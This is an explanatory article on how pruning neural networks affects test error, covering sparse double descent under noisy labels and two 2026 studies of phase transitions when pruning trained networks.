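Pruning a network that has fitted wrong labels can make its test error rise, then fall, then rise again. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on data with 20%, 40% or 80% wrong labels. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights and retrained the network, usually from near its original starting weights. This left about 11% of the weights after ten rounds and about 1% after 20. Sparsity here means the share of individual weights set to zero.

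Light pruning changed little. With more pruning, the network could still fit nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, but its test accuracy fell. Once it could no longer fit them all, test accuracy rose, often above that of the full network. This usually required removing more than 90% of the weights. With still fewer weights, both training and test accuracy collapsed. When more labels were wrong, pruning began to hurt test accuracy at lower sparsity, and the range where it helped moved to higher sparsity.

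The beneficial range is evidence that sparsity can improve generalisation by preventing a network from memorising errors. When the researchers restored the deleted weights and continued training, the network overfitted again, even with a small learning rate. The harmful range shows that a sparser network does not always generalise better. Even random pruning could produce both ranges.

It is less clear why moderate pruning does harm. He, Xie and colleagues suggest that it forces the weights to move further from their starting values. On MNIST, this distance rose and fell roughly in step with the test error, but the match was weaker on CIFAR-100. They also found that a pruned network sometimes performed better with new random starting weights than with its original ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the lottery-ticket hypothesis.

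The effect was rarely visible without wrong labels. It could also nearly disappear when the researchers used the best test accuracy during training instead of the final accuracy. Each point on the curve comes from a separately retrained network, so the curve shows how final performance depends on sparsity rather than a sudden improvement within one training run.

### Pruning a finished network

Two 2026 studies look for phase transitions by removing parts of trained networks. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten characters, then deleted the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, retraining briefly after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of accuracy, but performance collapsed when around 1% remained. They fitted power laws to the decline and interpret it as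 a continuous phase transition.

The network's ability to learn depended on which connections remained, as well as how many. It could still learn, though less well than the original, when the surviving connections were shuffled but each unit kept the same number of them. It could not learn when the same total number of connections was chosen completely at random.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, switched off random units at one rate during training and at another when they tested the finished network. They classified the results by whether more training data lowered the test loss, raised it or made no difference. With 70% of the units off during testing, the outcome depended on the rate in training:

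| Units off during training | Effect of more training data on test loss |
|---|---|
| less than about 25% | raises it |
| about 25–70% | lowers it |
| more than about 70% | almost none |

The curves for different amounts of data crossed at the boundary between harm and benefit, as expected at a phase transition. Pan and colleagues suggest that this transition resembles a type known from two-dimensional physical systems.

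In both studies, the sudden change is a loss of ability when too little of the network remains. Most of the pruning in the first study did little harm, so a network could become sparser during training without any sudden change in performance. The loss does not show that shrinking a network can produce a new ability. Pan and colleagues examined only finished networks and left how these phases develop during training to future work.
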